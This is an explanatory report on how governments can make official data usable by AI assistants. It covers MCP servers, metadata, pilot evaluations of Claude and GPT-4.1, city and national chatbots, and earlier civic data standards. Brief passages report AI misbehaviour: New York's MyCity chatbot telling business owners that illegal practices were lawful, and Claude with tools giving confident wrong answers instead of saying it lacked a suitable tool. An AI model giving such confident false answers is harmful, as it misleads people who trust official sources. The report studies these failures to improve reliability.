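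An assistant can write code to query an API by following its documentation. This requires only an API and a good explanation of it, and the assistant can make any query the API allows. In July 2025, GPT-4.1 wrote valid queries only 17% of the time. For PLACES, it sometimes found the right endpoint but almost always got the parameters wrong. Most of its queries for USAspending, which has fuller documentation, needed only small corrections.

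Newer models write much better code and can try again after an error message, so the 17% is out of date. Better programming helps less when a query runs without an error but returns the wrong row, which could happen if the agent mistook the release year for the survey year. To catch that mistake, the agent needs to find where the documentation or the data distinguishes the two years.

If agents can reliably write their own queries, some MCP servers may prove unnecessary. Keller told the seminar that data owners should take the protocol seriously but called it "one of many answers". For an agency with a small budget, improving the API and its documentation is probably the safer first investment, because an MCP server depends on both and agents that write code can use them too.

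### The metadata an assistant needs

All of these routes depend on how well the publisher describes the data. To find the Worcester figure, an assistant needs a title and description that match the question's wording, and a statement of which places and years the dataset covers. To read the figure correctly, it needs the unit, since 35 could be a percentage or a number of people in thousands. It also needs the definition of short sleep, which in PLACES is less than seven hours on average in a 24-hour period.

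Caveats can change the answer. One question in the pilot was whether Brooks County or Cameron County had the higher rate of diabetes in 2022. Cameron's estimate was slightly higher, but the correct answer was that the confidence intervals were too wide to show a meaningful difference. An assistant that received only the two percentages would have named Cameron.

The UK guidelines include a checklist for people who want to use a dataset with AI. They should know what every table and field means, when the recorded events happened, and how often the publisher updates the data. The checklist also calls for tracking versions and changes to the structure, and for documenting the data's origin and its known errors and biases. The guidelines add that no universal checklist can determine whether a dataset is ready, because that depends on how it will be used.

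They also report that the National Archives, which holds the UK's official records, thinks information may sometimes need simplifying for AI, even if it loses some precision. A simpler record is easier for a model to read, but simplifying can drop a condition, which is what led to incomplete answers about voting.

Detailed descriptions can already work well. The National Archives also publishes UK legislation and case law. The Government Digital Service (GDS) assessed its legal data with the Archives and found the data close to AI-ready. GDS's *Data maturity* (2026) argues that even good data are not AI-ready if the people responsible for them don't understand them or govern them well.

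Publishers can write metadata in a standard format so that software can find each item. One such format, for catalogue entries, is DCAT (the Data Catalog Vocabulary), and US agencies must use a version of it. The DCAT record for one of CDC's PLACES datasets has separate fields for the access level ("public") and a contact address, but most of the rest is in a long description. In the 2023 release, this kind of free text states that the sleep figures come from an older survey than most of the other figures. A language model can read that note, but a program that checks only the date fields would miss it.

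DCAT mainly describes a dataset as a whole. Croissant, a newer format for machine-learning data that builds on schema.org, also describes the files and the columns inside them. A publisher could use it to attach a definition and a unit to the sleep column. Someone still has to gather this information, which can be laborious. America's DataHub found that when the explanations were spread over column headers, web pages and PDFs, even advanced software needed a person to put them together correctly. It recommends keeping the explanations with the data or linking them clearly.

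### NDL-Lite and the data that agents passed over

In the Open Data Institute's trial of a National Data Library, the connection worked but the data was poorly described. Elena Simperl, the institute's director of research, writes in *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* that the prototype, NDL-Lite, held 38 gigabytes of data in more than 100,000 files from six public-sector sources. Processing the data took four months, according to Sim in *UK’s National Data Library Faces Data Quality Challenges in Early Trial*.

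The institute collected the files, cleaned them and converted them to standard formats. It also appears to have prepared them for search by meaning, since the Open Data Institute's *NDL Core Data Pipeline* describes how its software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "burglary" can find a table about break-ins.

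When the data were good, an AI agent took less than a minute to combine official figures on electric vehicle charging points with transcripts of debates in Parliament and produce a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* concludes that a prototype is not hard to build, even with limited resources.

The prototype did badly on crime statistics. A search returned datasets that looked relevant, but many came from individual local authorities and could not be combined or compared. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not changed since 2018. A newer version existed, but the prototype could not get it through the API of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Horton reports that even following recorded crimes through to charges or convictions was hard to do consistently.

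The agents passed over official datasets because of vague titles, missing metadata and inconsistent formats. They searched the web instead and used news articles and commercial databases, which Simperl considers less reliable. She does not say how often this happened, so the trial is better evidence of the problem's causes than of its size.

The ONS data were an exception. They had no attached metadata, but Simperl found them easy to use because their titles were clear and the tables were clean and consistent. For a simple economic series, formal metadata may therefore matter less than a title that matches the question. Metadata would matter more for PLACES, because a title could not explain which survey year applies to which measure.

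Shared definitions would have helped with the crime data. *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science* (Meroño-Peñuela, Massey and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standard vocabularies for the library, so that departments would use the same terms for the same things. An MCP server cannot supply shared definitions afterwards. If two councils count offences differently, it will return both figures without reporting an error.

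Simperl considers it unacceptable for AI systems to use whatever they can find online instead of public data. She is right for many questions, but an agent that needed recent national crime figures had good reason to look beyond a Home Office file that ended in 2018.

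## Do answers improve when the assistant uses the feed?

In the most detailed test so far, connecting Claude Sonnet 4 to two US federal datasets raised its accuracy from 18% to 95%. Mendoza and colleagues ran this pilot test as fellows of the US Digital Corps, a government programme for early-career technologists. The gain is far too large to be due to chance. But the fellows asked only a few dozen questions, most of them written to suit the data, and the models date from mid-2025. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy in everyday use today.

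### The pilot, round by round

The fellows wrote 18 questions about PLACES, the local health dataset, and 22 about USAspending, the record of federal contracts, grants and loans. Some questions called for a number, such as the share of adults in Miami-Dade County with asthma. Methodology questions were about how the data work, such as how PLACES defines short sleep. Interpretation questions required a comparison or a trend. The team asked each question in a new chat so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones, and graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer.

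The free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) were asked every question ten times on 24 July 2025. Both models did well on methodology questions. ChatGPT got 93% of those about PLACES right and Gemini 88%, and both got 100% on USAspending, probably because ordinary web pages explain the terms. They did much worse with numbers. ChatGPT gave a wrong PLACES figure in 73% of trials, usually because it confused the release year with the survey year, and Gemini declined to answer in 63%.

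Four days later the fellows checked whether better prompts would help. They took six questions per dataset, all asking for data, and put each one to GPT-4.1 in seven ways:

1. The question alone
2. The question with a request to cite sources
3. The question with a request to cite sources and justify the choice
4. The question with the dataset's name
5. A request to write the API query that would answer it
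6. The same request with a link to the API's documentation
7. The question with the API's reply pasted in

The first four prompts produced almost no correct numbers. Even when the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4.1 often used news articles and other second-hand sources with old figures instead. When it had to write a query, it usually got some detail wrong. When the reply was pasted in, to imitate a server that works perfectly, GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly.

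GPT-4.1 could therefore understand tables of official data but could not fetch them. This is the pilot's most useful result because it identifies access as the problem. However, it rests on only 12 pasted replies, each containing the right data. A model that reads short, correct replies accurately may still misread a long one or fail to notice that a reply covers the wrong year.

For the last round, on 1 August, the team built an MCP server for each dataset and switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which they describe as the only model that supported MCP at the time. They wrote ten new questions for PLACES. They also sorted the 22 USAspending questions into 19 that their server's tools could answer and three that needed tools they hadn't built.

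Without the server, Claude never tried to give a PLACES figure and instead told the user how to find it. With the server, it answered all ten questions correctly in every trial. On USAspending, it got 17 of the 19 questions right. Of the other two, it missed one because part of the API was down and got the other partly right.

### Why the pilot has several baselines

Accounts of the pilot quote different "before" figures, which come from different models and rounds.

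| Accuracy without a server | Model | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | ChatGPT and Gemini | Retrieving USAspending data |
| 2.1% | ChatGPT and Gemini | Retrieving PLACES data |
| 5% and 0% | ChatGPT and Gemini respectively | Simple retrieval questions, ten trials each |
| 4.2% | ChatGPT | Retrieval with improved prompts |
| 18% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Both datasets in the final round |

Claude's 95% should be compared with its own 18%, a gain of 77 percentage points. FedScoop instead compared it with the other two models' 0% and 2.1%, which makes the gain look larger. In the fellows' own announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) incorrectly describe the improvement as 95%.

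The smallest figures reflect very few correct answers. Six questions under the four ordinary prompts make 24 answers, and one correct answer out of 24 is 4.2%, so the difference between 5% and 4.2% probably means nothing. The fellows don't show how they reached 2.1%. Averaging ChatGPT's 5% and Gemini's 0% would give 2.5%.

They don't show how they calculated 18% and 95% either, but a simple average of the two datasets' scores fits both figures. With the servers, the average of 100% and 89.5% is about 95%. Without them, Claude scored nothing on PLACES and got seven USAspending questions right. If all seven were among the 19 that the server covered, that is 37%, and the average is 18%. Weighting every question equally would instead give 24% without the servers and 93% with them, which is still a large gain.

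The averages also understate how much the server helps, because seven of the 19 USAspending questions were about methodology and Claude could answer many of those from web pages. The other 12 called for data, and Claude got at least ten of them right with the server.

### Refusals fell, sometimes for the wrong reason

In the first round, ChatGPT refused 22% of the data retrieval questions and Gemini refused 80%. With the servers connected, Claude refused in 3.4% of trials. Mendoza and colleagues call the lower refusal rate an unintended side effect, because a model with tools was more likely to attempt an answer even when it had no suitable tool.

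The percentages alone don't prove that. They compare different models, and 3.4% is one in 29, where 29 is the number of questions the servers were built to handle. If that is where the figure comes from, it leaves out the questions that Claude had no tool for. Within the 29, a fall in refusals is an improvement. On PLACES, Claude went from refusing every question to answering every question correctly.

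The better evidence comes from the three USAspending questions that the server didn't cover, such as how much the Department of Education had committed in direct payments to individuals in the 2020 financial year. Without the server, Claude tended to say that it couldn't find such figures, but with it, Claude sometimes used tools meant for other purposes and gave a wrong answer. If it got none of the three right, its score on all 22 questions was 77%, well below the 89.5% in the summary.

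Three questions are weak evidence for a general rule, but every real server will have gaps like these, and its users won't know where they are. The fellows worry that people trust a confident wrong answer more than an admission that no answer is available. They suggest, but didn't test, instructing the model to decline questions outside a tool's scope and having the server report its limits when a request fails.

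### Weaknesses in the design

The same team built the servers, chose the questions and graded the answers. The ten PLACES questions asked for single values, comparisons and regional rankings, which the team had built tools to provide. The agency's experts helped with the USAspending questions, so those are a fairer test.

Every prompt in the final round also named the dataset. A member of the public is more likely to ask how many people nearby sleep badly, without mentioning PLACES. The assistant would then have to identify PLACES as the relevant dataset and find the right server, perhaps among hundreds. The pilot did not measure how often it would succeed.

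The 100% score comes from ten questions. Repeating each question shows whether the model is consistent, but doesn't test it on a wider range of questions. (The fellows give ten trials per question in their text and five in the caption to their PLACES chart.) If Claude's true accuracy on questions like these were 74%, it would still get all ten right about one time in twenty. Even so, the server almost certainly helped a great deal.

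The answer key has problems as well. One question in the first round asked which Florida county had the most adults with depression. The key gives Bradford County, with 5,110, or, on age-adjusted figures, Putnam County, with 14,934. The same key lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade, so that county can hardly have fewer than 15,000 with depression. The team appears to have looked up the highest rate instead of the highest number. That error didn't affect the test of the servers, but the test kept a vague question about which states had the largest yearly increase in disaster spending. According to the key, there is no easy way to answer it.

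For an agency deciding what to build now, the choice of comparison matters more than any of this. Claude using the server was compared with Claude using the web. GPT-4.1 wrote API queries but, unlike modern agents, could not run them, see the errors and try again.

### Letting the model write code

*OGD4All* (Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Zurich's open data that finds relevant datasets and writes code to analyse them.

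The model first searches the dataset descriptions by meaning, using up to three queries per question. If no dataset fits, the system tells the user and stops. Otherwise it loads the files, and the model writes Python code, checks the output or error message, and continues for up to 20 steps. Users can inspect the code and data behind each answer.

The researchers wrote 199 questions, of which 169 had an answer in the data and 30 did not. The system had to pick the relevant datasets from 430, and nearly a third of the answerable questions required two or more of them. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best. It got 98% of the answerable questions right and declined to answer almost all of the unanswerable ones. Four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, scored between 61% and 69%, partly because they wrote poor code.

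The 98% overstates the accuracy a user would have experienced, because the researchers gave the model the correct datasets so they could score its analysis separately. In the search stage, GPT-4.1 found 94% of the relevant datasets. If each missing dataset spoiled an answer, the combined accuracy would be about 92% at best. The researchers also built the 169 questions from 70 templates, changing details such as the district, and worded each question precisely enough to have only one answer, so they did not test vague questions.

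GPT-4.1 is the same model that found almost no correct figures in the federal pilot. The two tests used different data and questions, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, the results suggest that the model was already capable enough in 2025 but, in the federal pilot, lacked the usable files, good descriptions and place to run code that Zurich supplied without an MCP server.

The Zurich system also handled missing data much better. Before it tries to answer a question, it checks whether any dataset can answer it, and it can stop if none can. The federal servers gave Claude tools with no comparable step. An agency could build the same check into its server, though it may work less well when a suitable dataset exists but lacks the year or category the user wants.

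GPT-4.1 still repeatedly got the share of public parking spaces reserved for disabled people slightly wrong, because datasets overlapped. Siebenmann and colleagues could find the cause by reading the code. They report no errors from invented data. Six experts from the city administration watched a short video of the system and still named incorrect information as their main concern.

### Can stronger agents do without the feed?

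Agents that write and correct their own queries may make some MCP servers unnecessary. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the pilot with 2026 models, so the size of the server's advantage today is unknown. It has probably shrunk, since Claude scored zero on PLACES because it couldn't reach the data, and better agents can often get around such obstacles.

But an agent that queries an agency's API is still using an official data feed. If the agency published only PDFs, or charts without the underlying figures, the agent would have to do much more work and its results would be less certain. Stronger agents therefore weaken the case for building MCP servers for well-documented APIs much more than they weaken the case for publishing queryable data. A server is still worth building if it is much faster or includes information missing from the documentation, such as which survey year belongs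 to which release.

Work from 2026 suggests that access alone no longer fixes poor answers. *Improving How LLMs Handle Education and Workforce Pathway Data* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes a baseline evaluation that the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, published in May. In it, models often gave low-quality answers to questions about education and jobs data. A summary on Giving Compass, a website for donors, adds that the models answered different questions from the ones asked, that their mistakes were hard to detect, and that pointing them to the right sources and tools did not improve the results.

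This only partly contradicts the pilot. In the pilot, naming the dataset didn't help either, and a link to the documentation improved the USAspending queries without making them reliable. The remaining difference may come from the questions. Someone who asks whether a training course "leads to a good job" could mean earnings, employment or promotion, measured after one year or five. If the model picks the wrong measure, it will get the wrong number with no error message, even if the connection works perfectly.

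The US Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation are paying for a larger evaluation. Its original aim, according to America's DataHub (2025), was to test models on questions representing the whole range of federal statistics. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is running it on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. Each model answers once without added context and once with it, which is close to the comparison that a feed's supporters need. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* (2026) describes plans to offer the resulting tool to other agencies as a shared service.

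AI systems often miss footnotes, release notes and revision notes unless the prompt mentions them, according to NORC's published lessons in America's DataHub's *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data*. The lessons do not include accuracy scores. A feed that sends only the number would make this problem worse. Returning the notes in the same reply would at least give the model access to them.

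NORC also found that experts often reach a correct answer by different valid routes, so it advises graders to check the concept and the source instead of requiring a single reference answer. It warns that average scores hide difficult cases, such as ambiguous questions and data with known limits. The pilot included few of these cases, which is another reason to expect lower scores outside it.

Other tests reached similar conclusions. *Trusting your LLM*, by the research company Mathematica, describes a framework for testing models on survey records, which they must filter and weight before estimating anything about the population. It concludes that models need tools and access to the data for this work, but that their performance still varies widely, particularly in analysing causes. America's DataHub's *AI-Ready Data Products to Facilitate Discovery and Use* reports that the contractor BrightQuery,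 working on a related federal project, found that MCP could speed up access to well-kept data but could not replace good documentation.

Documentation written for the purpose may help more than existing manuals. Glama's *RAG Ablation Findings* (2026), from the developer of an unofficial Census server, compares a model working alone with one given 311 passages extracted automatically from three documents, and one given 35 expert notes drawn from the same documents. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model scored 1.13 alone, 1.80 with the passages and 1.58 with the notes for choosing the right data. For geography, the scores were 0.61, 1.31 and 1.52. This is one developer's informal write-up, so it is at most a hint, but a small statistics team could write 35 expert notes.

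### Assistants that answer from official text

Many questions people ask governments can't be answered from a table of data. Whether a landlord may turn down a tenant, or a shop may refuse cash, depends on rules written in prose. For such questions, governments have built assistants that search official pages and write an answer from the passages they find, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

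The Government Digital Service tested its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, with about 1,000 invited users in late 2023. Nearly 70% of users called the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to findings published in January 2024. However, the answers were not accurate enough for a government website. In a few cases the assistant made something up, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. In November 2024 the service began a larger trial, open to up to 15,000 business users.

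New York City released its MyCity chatbot to the public much sooner, in October 2023. It was supposed to help business owners with information from the city's own web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that the chatbot was telling them they could do things that are illegal in New York. It said that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. When ten of The Markup's staff asked about vouchers, all of them got the wrong answer.

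The city left the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

The law in these cases was clear and the city had explained it, so a better source would not have been enough. Either the search missed the relevant page or the model didn't use it, and an outsider can't tell which. The voucher answer, which is wrong in New York, may have come from the model's training text, since landlords in many other parts of the United States can lawfully refuse vouchers. An assistant that relies on official pages needs to check each claim in its answer against the passages it found, and to decline when none supports the claim.

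Text can be a good source when one page answers the question directly. In the federal pilot, ChatGPT and Gemini answered between 88% and 100% of methodology questions without a server. But people who ask about their own situation often use different words from the law, and the answer may depend on an exception on another page. Structured records could settle the most common questions. A record might contain the rule that New York landlords may not refuse housing vouchers, with its legal source and any exemptions. Someone with legal training would have to write each record, and no agency could cover every situation a person might describe.

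Governments are still launching their own assistants. Washenko (2026) reports in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* that the administration wants America.gov to become the main portal for federal services. In October 2026 the Office of Personnel Management released a test version of a chatbot for federal workforce data, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). The workforce chatbot mostly has to find and read figures, the task that improved so much in the pilot. A general portal will also get questions like those MyCity answered wrongly, and its users may trust the official name as readily as some GOV.UK Chat users did.

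## Which earlier civic data standards were adopted, and why?

A data feed is useful only while a public body keeps publishing it and somebody keeps using it. Feeds for AI assistants are too new to have much of a record of either, but governments and non-profit groups have published other civic data in shared formats since the mid-2000s. Some of these formats are now very common, though most people who depend on them have never heard of them. Others spread widely until a large company stopped showing or supplying the data.

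### Transit timetables

Until 2005, online maps could plan a trip by car but not by bus or train, according to Azavea's *General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS)*. That year Bibiana McHugh, an IT manager at TriMet, the transit agency in Portland, Oregon, contacted Google and found that one of its engineers was already working on the problem. TriMet and Google designed a timetable format that Google's trip planner could read, and this format became GTFS.

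A GTFS feed is a set of plain-text tables. One lists the stops and their coordinates, another the routes, and another the time each bus or train reaches each stop. To plan a journey, an app finds the stops near both ends and searches the tables for trips that connect them. A companion format, GTFS Realtime, carries delays and vehicle positions.

Google Maps drove the early growth, according to Trillium's *Life and Growth of Transport Data Standards*. It was free and useful to riders, and agencies had to supply their timetables in this format to appear in it. From 2007, agencies could also check their files for errors with a validator program.

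In the early years of the General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS), Streetsblog SF reported that New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority and New Jersey Transit had licensed their timetables only to Google. Google didn't pay for the data, but the agencies supplied it because so many people used Google's maps.

TransitFeeds, a public catalogue, listed 944 feeds worldwide on 1 January 2019 and about 1,330 two years later, according to Caltrans, California's transportation department. Its replacement has more than 6,000, according to MobilityData's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, but that number overstates how many timetables there are because it includes real-time and bike-share feeds. METRO Magazine, a trade publication, reports that hundreds of transit systems in the United States and thousands worldwide publish GTFS data.

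Transit agencies generally pay to produce their own GTFS feeds, but some need help. A state programme in California created feeds for 27 agencies. MobilityData, an independent non-profit, oversees the GTFS format. Anyone can propose a change to it, according to MobilityData's *Why use GTFS*.

Google is now one of many GTFS users. MobilityData's *GTFS Features Adoption Tracker* compares ten apps and routing programs, including Google, Transit and Rome2Rio, by the parts of the format they use. One developer doesn't use the field for wheelchair access at stops, but might if it could rely on the data being consistent. So even in a successful standard, developers may not use a field that publishers fill in unevenly. The US government now uses GTFS data too, to compile its National Transit Map, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *National Transit Map Agencies* (2026) explains.

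### Emergency warnings

A message in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) describes an emergency in a fixed set of fields, including the type of hazard, the area affected, how urgent, severe and certain the danger is, and what people should do. An authority writes the alert once, and other systems can turn it into a phone message, a television caption or a siren. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, dates the first version to 2004 and the current one, 1.2, to 2010.

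The United States built its national alert system on CAP after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. State and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama had not used the existing broadcast alert system before the storm made landfall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026). The new system accepts a CAP message, checks the sender and the format, and passes the alert to broadcasters, phone networks and weather radio.

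The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the system, and more than 1,800 authorities use it, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*. State and local governments can use it for free, but they need approved software. The Congressional Research Service lists cost among the concerns that may discourage them from using it.

Other countries' alerts also have many users. Christian's *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training* (2026) describes several, including Google, which shows alerts in Search and Maps, and MeteoAlarm, which combines warnings from 41 European weather services. A free server run by volunteers collects alerts from more than 200 feeds. A Red Cross hub gathers about 5 million alerts every quarter, according to UNDRR's *Common Alerting Protocol as cornerstone for digital MHEWS*.

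Adoption is weaker among publishers. The ITU, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the Red Cross had called for every country to be able to issue CAP alerts by 2025. The table gives figures for June 2025 from WMO's *Early Warnings for All* (2025), worldwide and for three of WMO's six regions.

| Weather services | Able to issue CAP alerts | Share them consistently | Share none |
|---|---|---|---|
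| Worldwide | 63% | 34% | 43% |
| Europe | 82% | 74% | 22% |
| Africa | 85% | 6% | 45% |
| South-West Pacific | 23% | 14% | 72% |

The remaining services share some alerts, but too few to meet WMO's threshold. The last two columns count only alerts that reach WMO's global warning site, so a service that used CAP only within its own country would appear inactive.

Africa has the highest proportion of services able to issue CAP alerts but the lowest proportion that do so consistently. A WMO programme that provides training and free software focused on Africa first, and much of this work was recent. In 18 African countries that had begun to use the software, alerts rose from 22 in 2023 to 456 in 2024, according to WMO's *The Common Alerting Protocol, Milestones of Early Warnings for All* (2025). That is still only about 25 per country, but services may issue alerts more consistently as forecasters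 gain experience.

Adoption may also depend on money. Giorgi Grigolashvili, an emergency management specialist from Georgia, told the 2025 workshop that alerting systems in developing countries rely heavily on donors and suffer when funding stops. European services have better resources on average. They also have MeteoAlarm, which gives them an existing outlet for alerts and stricter rules for writing them.

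Alerts still vary despite the common format. Karl Gutbrod, co-founder of the private weather service meteoblue, told the workshop that CAP is well documented but permits too many variations. For example, publishers describe the affected area in different ways, which slows processing and introduces inconsistencies. The volunteers behind the free server reported that some authorities block automated access to their alerts or claim restrictions on their use, even though alerts are meant to reach as many people as possible.

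In an August 2026 letter, WMO was still asking its members to implement CAP and keep using it, but it described this as a recommended practice and asked for it only "where feasible" (WMO, 2026).

### Voting information and local services

According to the Voting Information Project's *Our History*, the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, reported in October 2008 that millions of Americans were going online with questions about voting before that year's general election but had no standard, reliable source of answers. Pew, Google and election officials then created the project to publish official polling places and ballot details.

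Election offices could expect to save money by taking part in the Voting Information Project. Pew had found that answering voters' questions online reduced phone calls and visits, according to Azavea's *Voting Information Project (VIP)*. Nine states took part at first, and 20 contributed data in the 2010 election cycle. By July 2017, 44 states and the District of Columbia were taking part, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Voting Information Project* (2017).

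Democracy Works became the Voting Information Project's main technical partner in 2013, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Voting Information Project Gets New Home* (2018). It took over the whole project in June 2018. Democracy Works' *Your Official Election Information, Delivered* lists current coverage as more than 40 states and the District of Columbia, so coverage appears not to have fallen after Pew left.

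According to Democracy Works' *Voting Information Project*, the organization collects, converts and checks election offices' information, so the offices don't have to master a data format. The offices approve the result before publication. The data then goes into the Google Civic Information API, where developers can request the polling place for an address.

This work needs staff for every election, and grants have helped pay for it. InfluenceWatch's *The Voting Information Project*, a page on a partisan watchdog site, names Pew, Google and several foundations among the funders.

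The same Google API used to list the representatives for an address, from Congress down to local office. In April 2024, Google's *Notice of Turndown of the Representatives API* (2024) gave users a year's warning that this part would close. Google explained that such data was scarce when it launched the service ten years earlier, but other providers could now supply it directly. Google's *MD06 Incorrect URL* (2025), a reply to a user's error report, gave the last day as 30 April 2025.

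Developers immediately asked who the other providers were. Google directed them to its own supplier, the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a non-profit that had been planning an API. In September 2024 the center confirmed it would not build one. It offered downloadable files, for a sliding-scale fee, to organisations whose aims matched its own and referred everyone else to three data vendors.

One developer wrote that the alternatives would cost about ten times his revenue. Another had found free data on Congress and state legislatures but not on local officials, whose details are spread across thousands of local government websites. The vendors who replied could fill only part of this gap. Ballotpedia's API covered the 100 largest cities and 32 other state capitals, and Cicero covered more than 400 cities and counties. These comments come from a few affected users and from companies selling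 such data, so they don't show how many services closed.

Google did add a tool that matches an address to standard codes for its electoral districts. Developers can use the codes to look up officials, but they need to get the list of officials from another source. A year after the closure, a user asked whether Google might create an API that returned the current officials for an address. Google replied in the same thread (Rausch, 2026, *Get Existing Elected Officials*) that it had closed its API for this.

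The parts of the API that cover elections and districts remain open. Public offices supply and approve the Voting Information Project's data for each election. The service for finding representatives depended on a non-profit to compile the data and a company to distribute it free, and no public body had a duty to replace either.

Open311 is a standard for requesting city services, named after the phone number for non-emergency requests in many North American cities. An app can use it to retrieve the list of problems a city accepts, submit the location of a pothole, and check later whether the city has dealt with it. Each city defines its own list, so an app that works in several cities must handle different categories for the same kind of problem. Open311 mainly carries information from residents to the government, so it is a weaker precedent for feeds of official facts than the standards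 for timetables or ballots.

### Labels for fact checks

ClaimReview is a close precedent for asking a technology company to treat certain sources differently, although it is not government data. Fact-checkers add a short piece of code to an article to record the claim, who made it, when, and their rating. Google used the code to show the claim and the verdict in search results. When it extended the feature worldwide, Google explained that it accepted only publishers that its algorithm judged authoritative.

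Fact-checkers have tagged more than 250,000 articles since 2015, according to Poynter (2025), a journalism non-profit. Google reported in 2019 that fact checks appeared more than 11 million times a day. They had over 120 million views in the European Union in six months of 2024, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025). The last two figures count how often the labels appeared, not how many people read them.

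Fact-checkers supplied the articles and tags without charge, and Google, which displayed the data, paid for some of the supporting work. It funded tools at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, from 2019 to 2025, and supported a database of tagged articles at Duke University.

On 12 June 2025 Google announced that it was removing ClaimReview from search results, along with six other kinds of markup, including those for courses and vehicle listings. Google (2025) said the features weren't commonly used and no longer added significant value. Fact-checkers had no warning, and Clara Jiménez Cruz of Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, complained that Google had not consulted them after ten years of collaboration.

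A Google spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that the change affected a very small percentage of results and that tests had found no effect on traffic to the articles. Even if that is true, traffic may not show whether the labels were useful, because people who read the verdict in the search results had no need to click. Similarly, an agency can't measure the value of official facts in AI answers by counting visits to its website.

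Fact-checkers were already publishing fewer tagged articles before Google's decision. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025. Funding has been a problem across the field since then. The lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) found 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026 and reported that more than 30 had stopped during 2025. Any further fall in tagging would therefore be hard to attribute to Google.

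The ClaimReview markup still works. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* describes how developers can search tagged fact checks, and any other search engine or AI developer can read the tags. Glenn Kessler, who helped develop ClaimReview in 2015, hopes language models will use it. Bill Adair of Duke University advises fact-checkers to keep tagging their work for the same reason, and so that technology companies aren't the only ones with a database of fact checks.

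### Standards required by law

Timetables, election data and fact checks spread mainly because publishers chose to take part. A government can instead order its own departments to publish.

US federal agencies have had to list their public datasets since 2013. The OPEN Government Data Act of 2019 requires a fuller inventory that also includes data they can't release, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026). Biden's White House budget office set out the remaining steps in January 2025, just before he left office. Entries must follow DCAT-US 3.0, the version of the DCAT catalogue format that the government published in 2026. Agencies had until 30 September 2026 to put their inventories online.

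A council of the agencies' chief data officers published a 78-page guide to the new format at the end of August, a month before the deadline. Its chair, Kirsten Dalboe, told FedScoop that a complete inventory by 30 September would "probably be very difficult". The guide recommends working in phases so that every agency can show progress. Dalboe doubted the work would ever be finished, since there is always more data to catalogue. Agencies also had to compile their inventories after large changes to the federal workforce, including their data teams.

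Part of the difficulty is that the law requires agencies to list datasets the public can't see, which many had not done before. For each one, an agency has to explain why it is withholding the data and decide how much it can safely reveal about it.

A good inventory could help AI assistants. Taka Ariga of the Data Foundation, a research group, gave the example of "CDC", which in government data can mean the Centers for Disease Control or a "calculated date of confinement". An assistant could use a proper description to identify which one it has found. But an agency could list all its data in the correct format and still keep the data in a file that no assistant could query.

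The European Union has been more specific. A 2023 regulation names "high-value" datasets in six categories: geography, environment, weather, statistics, companies and transport. Since June 2024, public bodies that hold these datasets have had to publish them through an API in machine-readable form, generally for free, and in many cases as bulk downloads too. This comes much closer to requiring a feed. It also limits the task, because a statistics office can check whether it has published a named dataset, whereas an American agency can never be sure its inventory is complete.

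Neither law ensures that anyone uses the data. For timetables and emergency alerts, the rules largely came after the data already had users. METRO Magazine reports on a requirement for transit agencies to submit GTFS data, but by then the format was already common and Google Maps had created demand for it. WMO made CAP a recommended practice in 2023, nearly two decades after the first version. Legal duties may work best when they get the remaining publishers to adopt a format that people already use, although two examples can't establish that.

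### What the successful standards had in common

Four conditions could explain why a standard spreads: a large company or institution that wants the data, a visible benefit to the publisher, a small and stable format, and a maintainer with funding.

| Standard | Large user | Benefit to the publisher | Format | Who maintains it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFS | Google Maps, then many others | Riders can find its services | A few plain tables, with additions over time | MobilityData, while agencies produce the feeds | In wide use |
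| CAP | Broadcasters, phone networks, Google | One alert reaches many channels | Same version since 2010 | Standards bodies, while governments and donors fund its use | Widespread, but often irregular |
| Voting Information Project | Google | Fewer calls and visits | Democracy Works converts the data | Democracy Works, with help from grants | More than 40 states |
| Representatives API | Apps that relied on Google | Little for public bodies | Simple lookup by address | Google and a non-profit supplier | Closed |
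| ClaimReview | Google Search | Verdicts visible in search results | A few labels on each page | Fact-checkers and Duke, partly with Google's money | Still published, but not shown in Google Search |
| US data inventories | None in particular | Agencies learn what data they hold | New version in 2026 | Federal government | Probably incomplete |

In these cases, a large user mattered mainly at the start. Google was the first to give transit agencies, election offices and fact-checkers a reason to publish in a shared format. But it was also the main distributor of the two services that suffered most, so a large user can evidently get a standard adopted without sustaining it.

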